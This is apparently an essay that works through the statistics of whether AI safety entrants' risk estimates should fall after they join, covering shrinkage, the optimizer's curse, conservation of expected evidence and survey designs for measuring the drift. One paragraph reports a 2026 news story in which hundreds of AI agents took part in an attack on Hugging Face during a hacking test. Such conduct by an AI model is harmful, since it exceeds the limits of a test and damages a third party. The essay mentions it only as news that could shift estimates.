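Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with what they call "disciplined skepticism". Before comparing the options, the analyst combines each estimate with a prior, which is a view of what such values are usually like, formed before seeing the estimates. The result is a weighted average of the two, and a noisier estimate gets less weight. This is called shrinkage, because it reduces the distance between the estimate and the prior average. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the formula is

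adjusted estimate = μ + ρ × (estimate − μ).

Here μ is the prior average and ρ is the reliability of the estimates, as before. Suppose a person's estimate of AI risk is 50%, the population mean is 5% and ρ is 0.8. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is 0 and the mean is −2.94, so the adjusted estimate is −2.94 + 0.8 × 2.94 = −0.59, or 36%. If ρ were 0.5, the adjusted estimate would be 19%.

After this adjustment, choosing the highest estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average. Among all the options whose adjusted estimate is, say, 7, the average true value is 7, even if the analyst picked one of them for being the highest. The formula includes neither the number of options nor the entry threshold, so someone who has shrunk an estimate properly doesn't need to know how strong the selection was and has no reason to expect the estimate to fall. People who join AI safety may or may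 not adjust their estimates in a similar way.

Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those nine labels ranged from 36 to 60, so anyone who trusted them would take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50.

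A player who knew about the dice could do better without opening any box. The dice alone would give the labels a standard deviation of about 8.2, and the actual standard deviation of the nine labels is about 8.5, so roughly 93% of their variance is noise. Their average is 48.6. Shrinking the 60 toward that average by 93% of the distance gives about 49, which is less than 50, so the player should take the box with the accurate label.

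The prior is hard to choose. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst should get these probability distributions, and several readers of the forum post asked the same. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the analyst's prior matches the real distribution of true values. A prior that is too wide, as it tends to be when the analyst doesn't know much, shrinks the estimates too little and leaves some of the curse in place. The forum post mentions a compromise from Smith and Winkler, shrinking toward a mixture of the prior average and the average of the estimates, which resembles what the player with the coin boxes did.

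Shrinkage works well when there are plenty of past results to learn from, though there are none for AI catastrophes. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of it in simulations and on real data at Meta. They report that it reduces bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions are substantially wrong.

### Ranking a hundred threats

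*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to AI risk, and the result casts doubt on such estimates. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival often rank them by estimated probability, and AI tends to come near the top. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who is critical of such estimates, simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats this way.

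The simulation first draws a true probability of extinction for each threat from a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few much larger ones. Here, threats that are ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare, and no threat has a probability below one in ten million. The simulation then multiplies each true probability by a random error to get an estimate, and about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Finally, it finds the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the threat's true probability. In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the top threat's estimate was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

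The formula for expected disappointment gives almost the same answer. Measured in powers of ten, the true risks have a standard deviation of only about 0.43, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Noise is therefore about 95.5% of the variance in the estimates, which have a standard deviation of 2.05. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the noise share, 0.955, by 2.05 and 2.46 gives 4.8 powers of ten, a factor of about 65,000. This result follows almost entirely from assuming a ρ of about 0.05, far below the 0.5 to 0.9 considered earlier for people's estimates of AI risk.

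titotal defends the power law by noting that many dangers roughly follow one, including earthquakes, floods, war deaths and terrorist attacks. But these are comparisons of small and large events of one type, and the simulation compares different types of threat. titotal concedes this point, and adds that if the argument is wrong, the power law is the likeliest reason. The choice does lean against the conclusion in one respect, because a power law has a longer tail than most distributions, and the curse is weaker when a few threats really are much more dangerous than the rest.

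Disagreement between experts is the evidence for the size of the errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' answers about extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The overestimate depends more on the size of the errors than on the number of threats. By titotal's rule of thumb, each additional power of ten in the errors' standard deviation multiplies the overestimate by about 100. Ten threats still give an overestimate of about 1,000-fold, and a thousand threats give about a million-fold.

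A commenter objected that these choices fully explain the result. Nearly all the true risks in the simulation lie between one in ten million and one in 100,000, a range the commenter thought much too narrow, and the errors cover about eight powers of ten, which the commenter thought too wide. titotal reran the simulation with more varied true risks and a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten for the errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. titotal also replied that the highest and lowest answers to some survey questions differ by 11 powers of ten.

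The objection seems right for AI risk. AI researchers' answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of about 2.1 in log-odds, or 0.9 powers of ten. If each answer contained an independent error as large as the simulation's, the answers would vary more than twice as much as they did. With errors of 0.9 powers of ten, the overestimate under titotal's rule of thumb would fall from 60,000 to a few hundred. Even that figure is based on counting all the disagreement among researchers as error, though some of it may reflect differences in knowledge.

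Answers could vary less than they should if people share their errors, and titotal thinks many do. The simulation usually has a different winner in each run, whereas real rankings keep putting AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases at the top. titotal attributes this to the small, closely connected community that studies such risks, through which an early overestimate of AI risk could have spread. Another commenter, Jack_S, found this hard to believe because Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a number of Chinese academics became worried about AI from quite different starting points, possibly because the arguments persuaded them. Jack_S also pointed out that the simulation's researcher never updates on evidence, and that its assumptions practically rule out threats with a high true probability.

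Neither has data that could settle how the belief spread. But if titotal is right about shared errors, those errors are part of the lasting component, so drift after entry wouldn't reveal them. titotal also doubts that discussion could correct errors this large. An estimate 50,000 times too high would still be 500 times too high after a hundredfold correction.

Most people who join AI safety have never ranked 100 threats, and many have only ever estimated one. titotal answers that the curse can still affect them indirectly, since people ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes only because somebody else ranked AI highly. They may also anchor on that earlier estimate or accept the faulty reasoning behind it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how opinions spread, which the simulation doesn't test. The simulation models selection among threats, which is also separate from selection among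 people.

titotal also simulated 50 threats with the original large errors and 50 "grounded" ones with errors half as large in powers of ten. Asteroids, for instance, have left a record that scientists can study. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but was in truth only a quarter as dangerous. This is the coin-box example again, on a larger scale. Another commenter, MaxReith, drew the practical conclusion that picking the highest estimate is still the best policy when all estimates are equally noisy, and can be a bad one when they aren't.

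Correcting for this would require shrinking the noisier estimates more. One commenter, Jim Buhler, questioned whether there is anything to shrink them toward. A new health program that looks far better than every well-studied one probably isn't far better, because the studied programs show what is normal. Buhler doubted that they can also show what is normal for a threat to human survival.

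## Who should expect the fall, and toward what value

Suppose Mia joins AI safety with a risk estimate of 35%. An observer who knows how people come to join the field expects estimates like hers to fall to about 25% on average. If Mia agrees with the observer, it is strange for her to keep saying 35%, just as it would be strange for a buyer to think a used car is worth $8,000 today while expecting to learn next week that it is worth $6,000. If she disagrees, either she or the observer seems to have made a mistake.

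### Conservation of expected evidence

The rule behind the car example is conservation of expected evidence. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This follows from the rules of probability. If H is an AI catastrophe and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

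Suppose Mia's estimate of AI risk is 35%, and she is about to read a study of whether safety tests catch AI systems that deceive their testers. She thinks there is a 40% chance of alarming results, which would raise her estimate to 50%. Reassuring results must then lower it to 25%, because 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%. If she thinks reassuring results would leave it at 35%, her present estimate is too low.

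The rule restricts only the average of Mia's possible future estimates, so she can still be fairly sure which way her estimate will move. She can be 80% sure that she will end up at 25%, as long as she expects to average 75% in the other 20% of cases. Someone at 35% can be up to 79% sure that her estimate will one day halve, because it could rise as high as 100% in the other 21% of cases, but she can be at most 50% sure that it will double.

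A long trend in one direction can also be consistent with the rule. A forum post, *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, gives the example of someone who believes that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will solve the problem first, at some random moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a solution is 50%, spread evenly over the next ten years. After five years without one, the estimate of catastrophe has risen steadily from 50% to 67%. The 25% chance that a solution would have arrived by then, taking the estimate to zero, exactly balances this rise.

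Rational estimates can also move a lot. Another post, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, calculates that an estimate which starts at 50% and moves one point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100% will make about 2,500 moves. From 35% it would make about 2,300. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, either total works out to four or five moves a week. A commenter objected that this depends on evidence arriving gradually. If a catastrophe would come without warning, the estimate should hardly move until it happened. In either case, one entrant's fall from 35% to 25% is weak evidence of anything.

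So Mia can change her mind often, and even think her estimate will probably fall, but she can't keep it at 35% while expecting it to average 25% later.

### Why an observer can expect what an entrant cannot

Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person's beliefs, and the observer's beliefs differ from Mia's. Suppose everyone starts out believing there is a 15% chance that AI is dangerous, meaning it will cause a catastrophe. A hundred people then each read a different set of articles. A set has a 60% chance of being alarming if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. An alarming set therefore triples the odds that AI is dangerous, which raises the reader's estimate from 15% to about 35%. Any other set lowers it to about 8%. The people at 35% join the field, including Mia.

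Mia expects no fall. If further learning reveals the answer, she thinks her estimate has a 35% chance of going to 100% and a 65% chance of going to zero, which averages 35%. The observer, who has read nothing, is still at 15%. He thinks there is an 85% chance that all the entrants' estimates will go to zero, so he expects their average to fall 20 points to 15%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same starting point, and he expects her estimate to fall because his own is lower.

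If Mia tells the observer about her articles, whether he should move up to 35% depends on how he met her. If he picked her at random from the hundred readers and she turned out to be alarmed, he should. If he met her by walking into the field's offices, he should keep his estimate, because he would have met someone alarmed there whether or not AI was dangerous.

### Entrants who have already allowed for selection

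In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that selection shouldn't affect a Bayesian's conclusions. A Bayesian starts from a prior and updates it on the data by the rules of probability. Senn (2008) explains in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* that the prior and the data already determine what she should believe about a quantity, whether she chose to look at it beforehand or because the data made it stand out.

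Senn illustrates this with a lab that tests ten similar drugs and picks the one with the best result. In his simulation, the drugs' true effects have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors have a variance of 4, so the reliability is 0.2. In half of the 1,000 runs he picked one of the ten drugs at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest reading. On average, the true effect rose by 0.19 for each unit of the reading among the random drugs and by 0.20 among the selected ones. Theory gives 0.2 for both. A drug with a reading of 3 therefore has an expected true effect of 0.6, even if it had the highest reading of the ten.

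Similarly, if people correctly shrink their first impressions to allow for noise before deciding whether to join, entrants' estimates will be higher than other people's but will not tend to fall.

Someone who takes a first impression at face value is in effect using a prior that treats every value as about equally plausible. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) shows, in a simulation of 100,000 genes, that even a Bayesian has to correct for selection when using this kind of non-informative prior.

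Entrants might also shrink their first impressions toward a different average than an observer would. Suppose Omar's first impression is 50% and he thinks a typical thoughtful person would say 20%. With ρ at 0.8, he settles on 43%. An observer who thinks the right average is 5% would have settled on 36%. Omar expects his estimate to stay at 43%, while the observer expects it to fall by seven points. Neither has made a reasoning error; they disagree about what well-informed people think on average. Omar might say that most people who would answer 5% have never thought about the question for an hour, and he could be right.

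This disagreement matters most for the people who join. In the discussion under Senn (2013), *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid commented that our conclusions can become far more sensitive to the prior when we choose what to study after seeing the data. If the population mean is 5% and someone's first impression is 8%, shrinking it toward the mean gives 7% with ρ at 0.8 and 6% with ρ at 0.5, so the choice of ρ hardly matters. For someone whose first impression is 50%, like Omar, the same values give 36% and 19%.

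### What other people's choices tell an entrant

Dawid thought that his result depended on an unreasonable kind of prior, and Senn explains why simply. Anyone who says that drugs' true effects follow a normal distribution with a certain mean and variance is claiming to know a lot. When Senn drew samples from such a distribution, even 1,000 true effects gave only a fair picture of its shape. Someone who already knows the distribution has nothing to learn from the other nine drugs in the test.

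Nobody knows the distribution of well-informed opinions about AI in this way. Senn's earlier paper covers the case where the group's average is uncertain too, and the other readings then matter. In his example, the reliability is two-thirds and the best drug has a reading of 3, so the simple method gives an expected effect of 2. Suppose the other drugs' readings average 1. If all the drugs are equally effective, his formula gives 1.6 with one other drug, 1.3 with four and about 1.0 with 99. If their true effects differ enough, the answer is still 2 or slightly higher.

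Most people who estimate AI risk are trying to estimate the same quantity, so their estimates are more like repeated measurements of one drug. In another of Senn's examples, someone measures one drug 200 times, splits the results at random into ten batches and reports the highest batch average. A Bayesian has to take the selection into account, because the other nine batches are also evidence about that drug.

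Mia is in the position of the highest batch. In the example with a hundred readers, her odds should halve for each other reader she finds whose articles were reassuring. The first would take her from 35% to 21%, the second to 12% and the third to 6%. If she instead finds one other reader who was also alarmed, she should go up to 61%. A sensible bidder for an oil tract makes a similar adjustment before the auction, lowering its bid because winning will mean that every other company thought there was less oil.

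An entrant can make this adjustment without any new facts about AI, but she needs to know what other people saw, and their career choices reveal little about that. If only one in ten alarmed readers join the field, hearing that somebody stayed out should move Mia only from 35% to 34%, because most alarmed readers stay out too. Surveys of what outsiders believe are better evidence, but an outsider who says 5% after two minutes' thought should count for less than one who has read what Mia has read.

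An entrant can also give too much weight to people in the field, whose opinions may come from the same few sources. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* points out that someone who treats each new convert to a belief as fresh evidence can end up too confident, and should then undo some of the updating.

So entrants' estimates can fall for the reason this prediction gives only if some entrants joined because of upward noise and had not already allowed for it. They might not have allowed for it because they reasoned poorly or didn't know what other people had seen.

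### Whether a predictable shift can be rational

Some philosophers doubt that a rational person's estimates must obey conservation of expected evidence, also called Reflection. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that people often violate it. Someone who spends an hour searching online for the cause of a strange pain can predict that the hour will make them more worried. When the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard, he had no opinion about a certain philosophical distinction, but he could predict that he would accept it if he went to Oxford, where most students did.

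Dorst argues that such shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people should be unsure how to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters. Someone who finds a word that fits knows that there is one. Someone who doesn't find a word can't tell whether none exists or they missed it, so they should stay near their original estimate of the chance that one exists. Finding a word raises the estimate a lot and not finding one lowers it only a little, so on average it goes up.

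A forum reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, quotes a version with numbers. There is a 50% chance that no word fits, a 25% chance that one fits and the player finds it, and a 25% chance that one fits and the player misses it. By the standard rules, a player who finds nothing should give a one-third probability that a word exists, and the average across all cases is 50%, the same as at the start. Dorst thinks that when the player misses a word, the letters will look subtly word-like, and a probability of two-thirds would be rational in that case. The average then rises to 58%.

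The reply's objection is that the player should decide in advance how likely each possible experience is if there is a word and if there isn't. Finding nothing, though the letters looked promising, is then evidence the player already knows how to weigh, and the predictable rise disappears. If people's estimates still drift, the drift is a mistake they make because these calculations are too hard for them.

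One commenter turned this into a bet. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the puzzle has a solution, with heads meaning it does, and a player expects to be 52% confident in heads after searching. The commenter pays the player 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. He also pays 48 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, to be delivered after the search. He has paid 98 cents and is certain to get a dollar.

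In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine such bets using the case of a woman who will be certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but will remain at 50% if it lands tails. Her probability of heads is 50% now, but she expects it to average 75% later. If she always knew her own beliefs, she could work out from her uncertainty that the coin had landed tails. Zollman and Dorst find that a person who doesn't always know her own beliefs may escape a guaranteed loss, but that these expected shifts in belief can last only if her actions don't reliably follow her beliefs. They leave open whether such a person is rational.

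Real people probably fit that description to some extent, since their answers vary from day to day and may not match how they act. But the examples of predictable shifts mostly suggest that entrants' estimates should rise. Much of AI safety research consists of looking for ways systems could fail. Finding one is unambiguous, like finding the word, but not finding one may only mean that the researcher missed it. Years of such work could raise a researcher's estimate, without any mistake if Dorst is right and by mistake if the reply is right. Either way, the rise could hide a fall caused by selection.

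If Mia accepts the selection argument, though, the ambiguity is little reason to keep her estimate at 35%. She has learned that her estimate is probably too high, which is a reason to lower it now.

### The truth and the population mean

Learning should bring people closer to the truth, which here means the estimate someone would reach with unlimited time to study the available evidence. The population mean can differ from that estimate. It enters the calculation because people's noise averages out to zero around it.

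If the whole population underestimates the risk because of some shared misunderstanding, the same learning that removes Mia's noise will also remove part of that misunderstanding, and raise her estimate. Let δ be the common shift in log-odds. Then

change in entrants' average = δ − post-entry drift.

The next table applies this to the main example, in which the population mean is 5% and entrants average 35% when they join. It assumes that learning has removed all the noise in their estimates.

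| Where the same learning takes the average outsider | Entrants, ρ = 1 | Entrants, ρ = 0.8 | Entrants, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 5% to 2% | 17% | 12% | 6% |
| stays at 5% | 35% | 25% | 14% |
| from 5% to 10% | 53% | 42% | 26% |
| from 5% to 20% | 72% | 62% | 45% |

With ρ at 0.8, entrants' estimates should fall from 35% to 25% if the population mean of 5% was right. If the evidence supports 10%, they should rise to 42%, even though just as many people joined because of noise. A small upward shift from learning could hide the fall. If outsiders who learned the same things would go from 5% to just under 8%, entrants' average would stay at 35%.

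A shift in everyone's estimates can also look like the drift. In the first row, entrants' estimates fall from 35% to 17% with no estimation noise, because everyone has learned that the risk is lower than they thought. People who never joined would have changed their estimates just as much, so such a fall would not prove that the AI safety field has misled itself.

The population mean can also be wrong because some entrants know more than other people. If an engineer joined because she understands why current safety methods fail, the lasting component of her risk estimate reflects that knowledge, and other people's estimates may eventually move toward hers.

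### When news moves everyone

Suppose that over three years entrants' risk estimates fall from 35% to 32%, while those of a comparison group who learned the same things but didn't join rise from 5% to 10%. The entrants' estimates fall by only three points, or 0.13 in log-odds, but the comparison group's rise by 0.75, so the entrants fall by 0.88 relative to the comparison group. They began 2.33 above it, so the relative fall is 38% of that selection excess, much more than the 20% expected in the main example, where ρ is 0.8.

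The noise share is 38% and ρ is 0.62 if learning has removed all of the entrants' noise, but the noise share is 76% if learning has removed only half of it.

Log-odds are the right scale for subtracting a common shift because people who interpret a piece of news in the same way move by the same amount in log-odds, even if they move by very different numbers of percentage points. By Bayes' rule, the news multiplies each person's odds of catastrophe by how likely the news was if a catastrophe is coming, divided by how likely it was if one isn't. Multiplying the odds by that ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the person's starting estimate.

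In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). News like this could move everyone's estimates. Someone who thinks such an event is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't would double their odds, which takes an outsider from 5% to 9.5% and an entrant from 35% to 52%. If entrants' estimates rose by less than this over those months, the downward drift might explain the difference.

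But entrants and outsiders may interpret the news differently. A safety researcher who had predicted for years that agents would break out of their tests may have learned little from the attack, while an outsider may have been shocked. If the news moved entrants only half as much as the comparison group, the drift in the example is 0.51 instead of 0.88, or 22% of the selection excess. The comparison then exaggerates the drift, because entrants had already expected such an event. The news could also move entrants more than outsiders, if entrants better understand why it is worrying.

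Conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities, not log-odds, so a rational person below 50% should expect her log-odds to fall slightly. Suppose Mia thinks her 35% has a one-in-three chance of doubling to 70% and a two-in-three chance of halving to 17.5%. Her expected probability is still 35%, but her expected log-odds are 0.13 lower, which converts back to 32%. This fall is as large as the entrants' visible fall in the example, but involves no selection. Someone at 5% with the same chances of doubling and halving should expect her log-odds to fall by 0.23, so a comparison group corrects for most of this effect and can overcorrect.

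### People who wrongly stayed out

People who join the field because of noise in their risk estimates are likely to correct more of that error than people whom noise kept out. Someone who joins because they misread a chart will spend years among people who know the chart, while someone who stays out for the same reason may never think about it again. Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. People stop trying things that disappointed them, so they don't find out when a bad first impression was wrong.

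In the main example, with ρ at 0.8 and the threshold at 20%, roughly 5.5% of the population joins only because of upward noise. These people make up more than a third of the entrants. Nearly 3% of the population stays out only because of downward noise, which is almost a quarter of the people who would have joined without noise.

As a result, the average estimate of the whole population falls when entrants learn. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan began with an average of 10%. Once the three who joined have lost the noise in their estimates, while Dan has learned nothing, the average of the four (in log-odds) falls to 8%. It would return to 10% if Dan learned as much as the others. The effect is tiny when few people join, because entrants are a small part of the population, but people like Dan still underestimate the risk.

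## How the fall could be measured

Measuring the fall requires asking the same people for their estimates before they join the field and again some years later. A survey of people who now work in AI safety can't show how their estimates have changed since they joined. Comparing newcomers with veterans isn't enough either, because the veterans may have needed a higher estimate to join, and some of the people who joined with them have left.

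Ashenfelter (2014), in *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, describes a similar problem from the early 1970s, when he had to find out whether government training programs raised people's earnings. Trainees earned less than a random sample of workers both before and after the program, so he could learn little by comparing the two groups at one time. Instead, he measured the change in the trainees' earnings and subtracted the change in the other workers' earnings to allow for changes in the labor market. Economists now call this method difference-in-differences.

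For AI safety, the comparison group should learn the same material as the entrants but not have chosen the field, because the estimates of people who only saw the same news wouldn't reflect any shift that the material itself causes. Students whose degree requires a course on AI safety might be suitable, or machine learning researchers paid to work through an entrant's reading list. Neither group would learn everything an entrant learns in three years on the job, and the paid researchers would also be slightly self-selected, because they agreed to read about AI risk.

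Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment would make such studies credible, and a fellowship could choose by lottery among equally qualified applicants. But for him regression to the mean was an obstacle to measuring the effect of training, and here it is what researchers want to measure. A lottery would show how much the fellowship changed people's estimates, but not how much of the change came from losing noise and how much from learning things that would have changed anyone's estimate. To separate the two, researchers would also have to teach the material to people who hadn't applied.

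### The average change

Write L for a person's lasting component, N for their estimation noise, δ for the common shift and w for the share of noise that learning removes. Let s₁ and s₂ be the survey noise in their two answers. Then

first answer = μ + L + N + s₁

later answer = μ + δ + L + (1−w)N + s₂

change = δ − wN + s₂ − s₁.

In the comparison group, N averages zero, so the average change is δ. Among entrants, N averages (1−ρ)σλ(z), as in the drift formula, so the average change is δ − w(1−ρ)σλ(z). Subtracting the comparison group's change from the entrants' change removes δ and leaves the drift.

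Survey noise averages zero in both groups because it did not cause anyone to join. It no longer averages zero if a fellowship admits people partly because of the estimates they gave, or if a researcher studies only entrants who gave high ones. Applicants may also exaggerate to seem committed. If they answer honestly three years later, their estimates will seem to have fallen. The first answer should therefore come from a separate questionnaire that nobody involved in admissions can see.

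### The slope

The other test looks at differences among the entrants. Those with the highest estimates should fall furthest. On average, noise is a share 1−ρ of the distance between a belief x and the population mean, so

expected change = δ − w(1−ρ)(x−μ).

Plotted against belief at entry, the expected change is a straight line with a slope of −w(1−ρ). Selection doesn't alter the slope, because leaving out everyone below the threshold only removes part of the line. A shift common to all entrants moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so this test needs no comparison group. In the main example, with ρ at 0.8 and all the noise gone, the slope is −0.2. An entrant who joined at 50% should fall to about 36% on average, and one who joined at 20% to about 15%.

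A fall in risk estimates is hard to measure because researchers see people's answers and not their beliefs. Someone who believes 20% and carelessly writes 35% will probably write something lower next time, without having changed their mind. This effect can be large. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) show in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that if the first and second measurements were unrelated random numbers with the same variance, the correlation between the first measurement and the change would be −0.71. They also mention trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with the highest pressure, a pattern that disappeared when researchers used better methods.

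Let V be the variance of entrants' beliefs and S the variance of the survey noise in one answer. The slope a researcher would find is

observed slope = −(w(1−ρ)V + S) / (V + S).

Even with no drift, the slope would be −S/(V+S), where S is the variance of the survey noise and V is the variance of entrants' beliefs. Selection makes this false slope steeper because it reduces V. In the main example, the population's beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.5, but entrants' beliefs are all above 20% and have a standard deviation of only 0.66. Survey noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would then produce a false slope of −0.36, almost twice the true one. Drift and survey noise together would give a slope of −0.49.

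Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction devised by Blomqvist. If k is the share of the variance in first answers that is survey noise, then

corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1−k).

With k at 0.36, the correction turns the observed slope of −0.49 back into −0.2. Researchers could estimate k by asking entrants the same question twice within a few weeks, though people who remember their first answer will make k look too small. They need to estimate k from entrants because beliefs vary much more in the whole population. There, the same survey noise is only a tenth of the variance, and using that figure would give a corrected slope of −0.43. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the body mass index of 500 children over five years, a thousand times for each set of assumptions. The correction was accurate on average when they knew the measurement error, and wrong when they set it too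 high or too low.

Another method is to collect two answers before entry, use one to calculate the change, and use the other to rank the entrants. A careless error in one answer then can't create a false slope. But the slope will be too shallow, about −0.13 in the example, because the ranking is imperfect. Dividing by the correlation between the two early answers, 0.64, corrects it to −0.2.

### Running both tests

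The next table shows what a researcher would find in the main example under different conditions. The survey noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other figures are changes in log-odds.

| What is at work | Entrants' average change | Change relative to comparison group | Slope among entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| Common shift of −0.47 only | −0.47 | 0 | 0 |
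| Survey noise only | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Drift and survey noise | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.49 |

Researchers need both tests because careless answers can look like drift in the slope, and reassuring news can look like drift in entrants' average. They can also check the two results against each other, because the slope times the selection excess should equal the average fall relative to the comparison group, which here is 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.47. If the average fell by 0.47 but the corrected slope was close to zero, something else probably lowered entrants' estimates. Perhaps they found their new colleagues less worried than they had expected, and all lowered their estimates by about the same amount.

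The slope is easier to measure in the comparison group than among the entrants. People outside the field have estimation noise too, and learning should remove it at the same rate, so their slope should also be −w(1−ρ). Their beliefs vary much more than the entrants' do, so survey noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would create a false slope of only −0.1. A researcher could multiply the comparison group's slope by the entrants' selection excess to predict the drift before looking at any entrant's later answers. This works only if the comparison group learns as much as the entrants and starts with estimates that are about as noisy.

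Asking people twice won't fix one weakness of the slope test. If alarming news raises the most worried people's estimates less than other people's, the slope will be negative even without any noise.

### Testing whether changes of mind are rational

Economists have a related test that doesn't require knowing what people learned. Augenblick and Rabin derive it from conservation of expected evidence in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; journal version 2021). If p is a person's probability for some event, their uncertainty is p(1−p), which is greatest at 50%, and the movement in their belief is the sum of its squared changes. A rational person's expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to what they hear.

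Augenblick and Rabin applied this to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting habit.

However, the test is a poor detector of drift after entry. For a single change from p to q, the excess movement is (2p−1)(p−q), so the test detects a tendency for beliefs to return toward 50%. An entrant whose estimate falls from 35% to 25% moves away from 50% and contributes −0.03, while one whose estimate falls from 65% to 55% contributes +0.03. A group with equal numbers of both would seem rational, even though every member's estimate had fallen by ten points.

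Augenblick and Rabin mention that the test can use a reference point other than 50%. If it uses the population mean of 5%, both of these entrants count as moving toward the reference point, which makes the test close to the slope test. They also advise using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. A fall from 35% to 25% contributes 0.01, so reaching 3 would take 300 such entrants.

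Even then, the entrants would all be estimating the same risk and hearing the same news, so a rational group's average estimate could fall a lot in one reassuring year.

The test may be more useful for finding out who has noisy beliefs. Before people join, a study could ask them for repeated forecasts on questions that will be answered within months, and measure how much each person overreacts. If the selection argument is right, risk estimates should fall most among the entrants who overreact most.

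### The rise before entry

If people join the field shortly after a chance event has pushed up their risk estimates, those estimates should rise before entry as well as fall after it.

Ashenfelter found the same pattern in reverse in the 1970s. Trainees' earnings dropped sharply just before they entered a program, since people look for training when they have lost a job or had a bad year. Some of them would have recovered without the training. He recalls that the estimated effect of training therefore depended a good deal on which earlier period he used for comparison.

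The same would happen with risk estimates. Suppose entrants' noise a year before joining had a correlation of 0.5 with their noise on joining, and their lasting components stayed the same. Their average noise a year before joining would have been half as large, which in the main example is 0.23 instead of 0.47. Their average estimate would have been 25% a few years before entry, before any of the accidents had happened, then about 30% a year before entry and 35% on entry, and it would eventually fall back to 25%. A study that compared estimates from a few years before entry with estimates from long after it would find no change, although the average had risen and fallen by ten points in between.

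One early survey is therefore not enough. Clinical trials for chronic pain have the same problem, because patients often sign up during a flare. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends assessing patients several times before treatment to learn their usual level of pain. A study of entrants might ask for risk estimates every three months and record when each person decided to change careers, because estimates should peak at the decision rather than on the first day of work.

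A rise in someone's risk estimate isn't enough to show that noise was involved. Their estimate would also rise if they read a strong argument, became convinced and changed career, and it would stay high if the argument held up. Only a rise that partly reverses points to noise, so the test depends on how much of the rise reverses.

Estimates may also rise little before people join. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used data from a large social experiment to see what trainees would have earned without training. They found that changes in whether people were working or looking for work drove them into the program more than changes in earnings did. Simple before-and-after comparisons, difference-in-differences, and methods that allowed only for earlier earnings all gave unreliable results. Similarly, people may join AI safety when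 they finish a degree or when a grant becomes available, after years of worry. A survey two years before they joined would then already include the noise in their estimates. The estimates should still fall after they join, but without having risen first.

### People who leave

Suppose 100 people join the field. Over three years, 20 of them become much less worried and leave. Their estimates each fall by 2 log-odds, which would take someone from 35% to about 7%. The other 80 stay and don't change their minds. A study that follows all 100 finds an average fall of 0.4 log-odds, almost as large as the drift in the main example. A survey of the field reaches only the 80 who stayed, and if the leavers had typical estimates when they joined, the field's average hasn't moved. The average still doesn't move if the leavers are replaced by 20 newcomers who are as worried as the first 100 were when they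 joined.

People who leave the field are therefore the most important to follow, and probably the hardest to reach. Someone who has decided that the worry was a mistake may not want to fill in another questionnaire about it, and losing such people would make the fall look smaller than it is. Others may leave because they have become more worried, for instance to go into politics or campaigning, and losing them would make the fall look larger.

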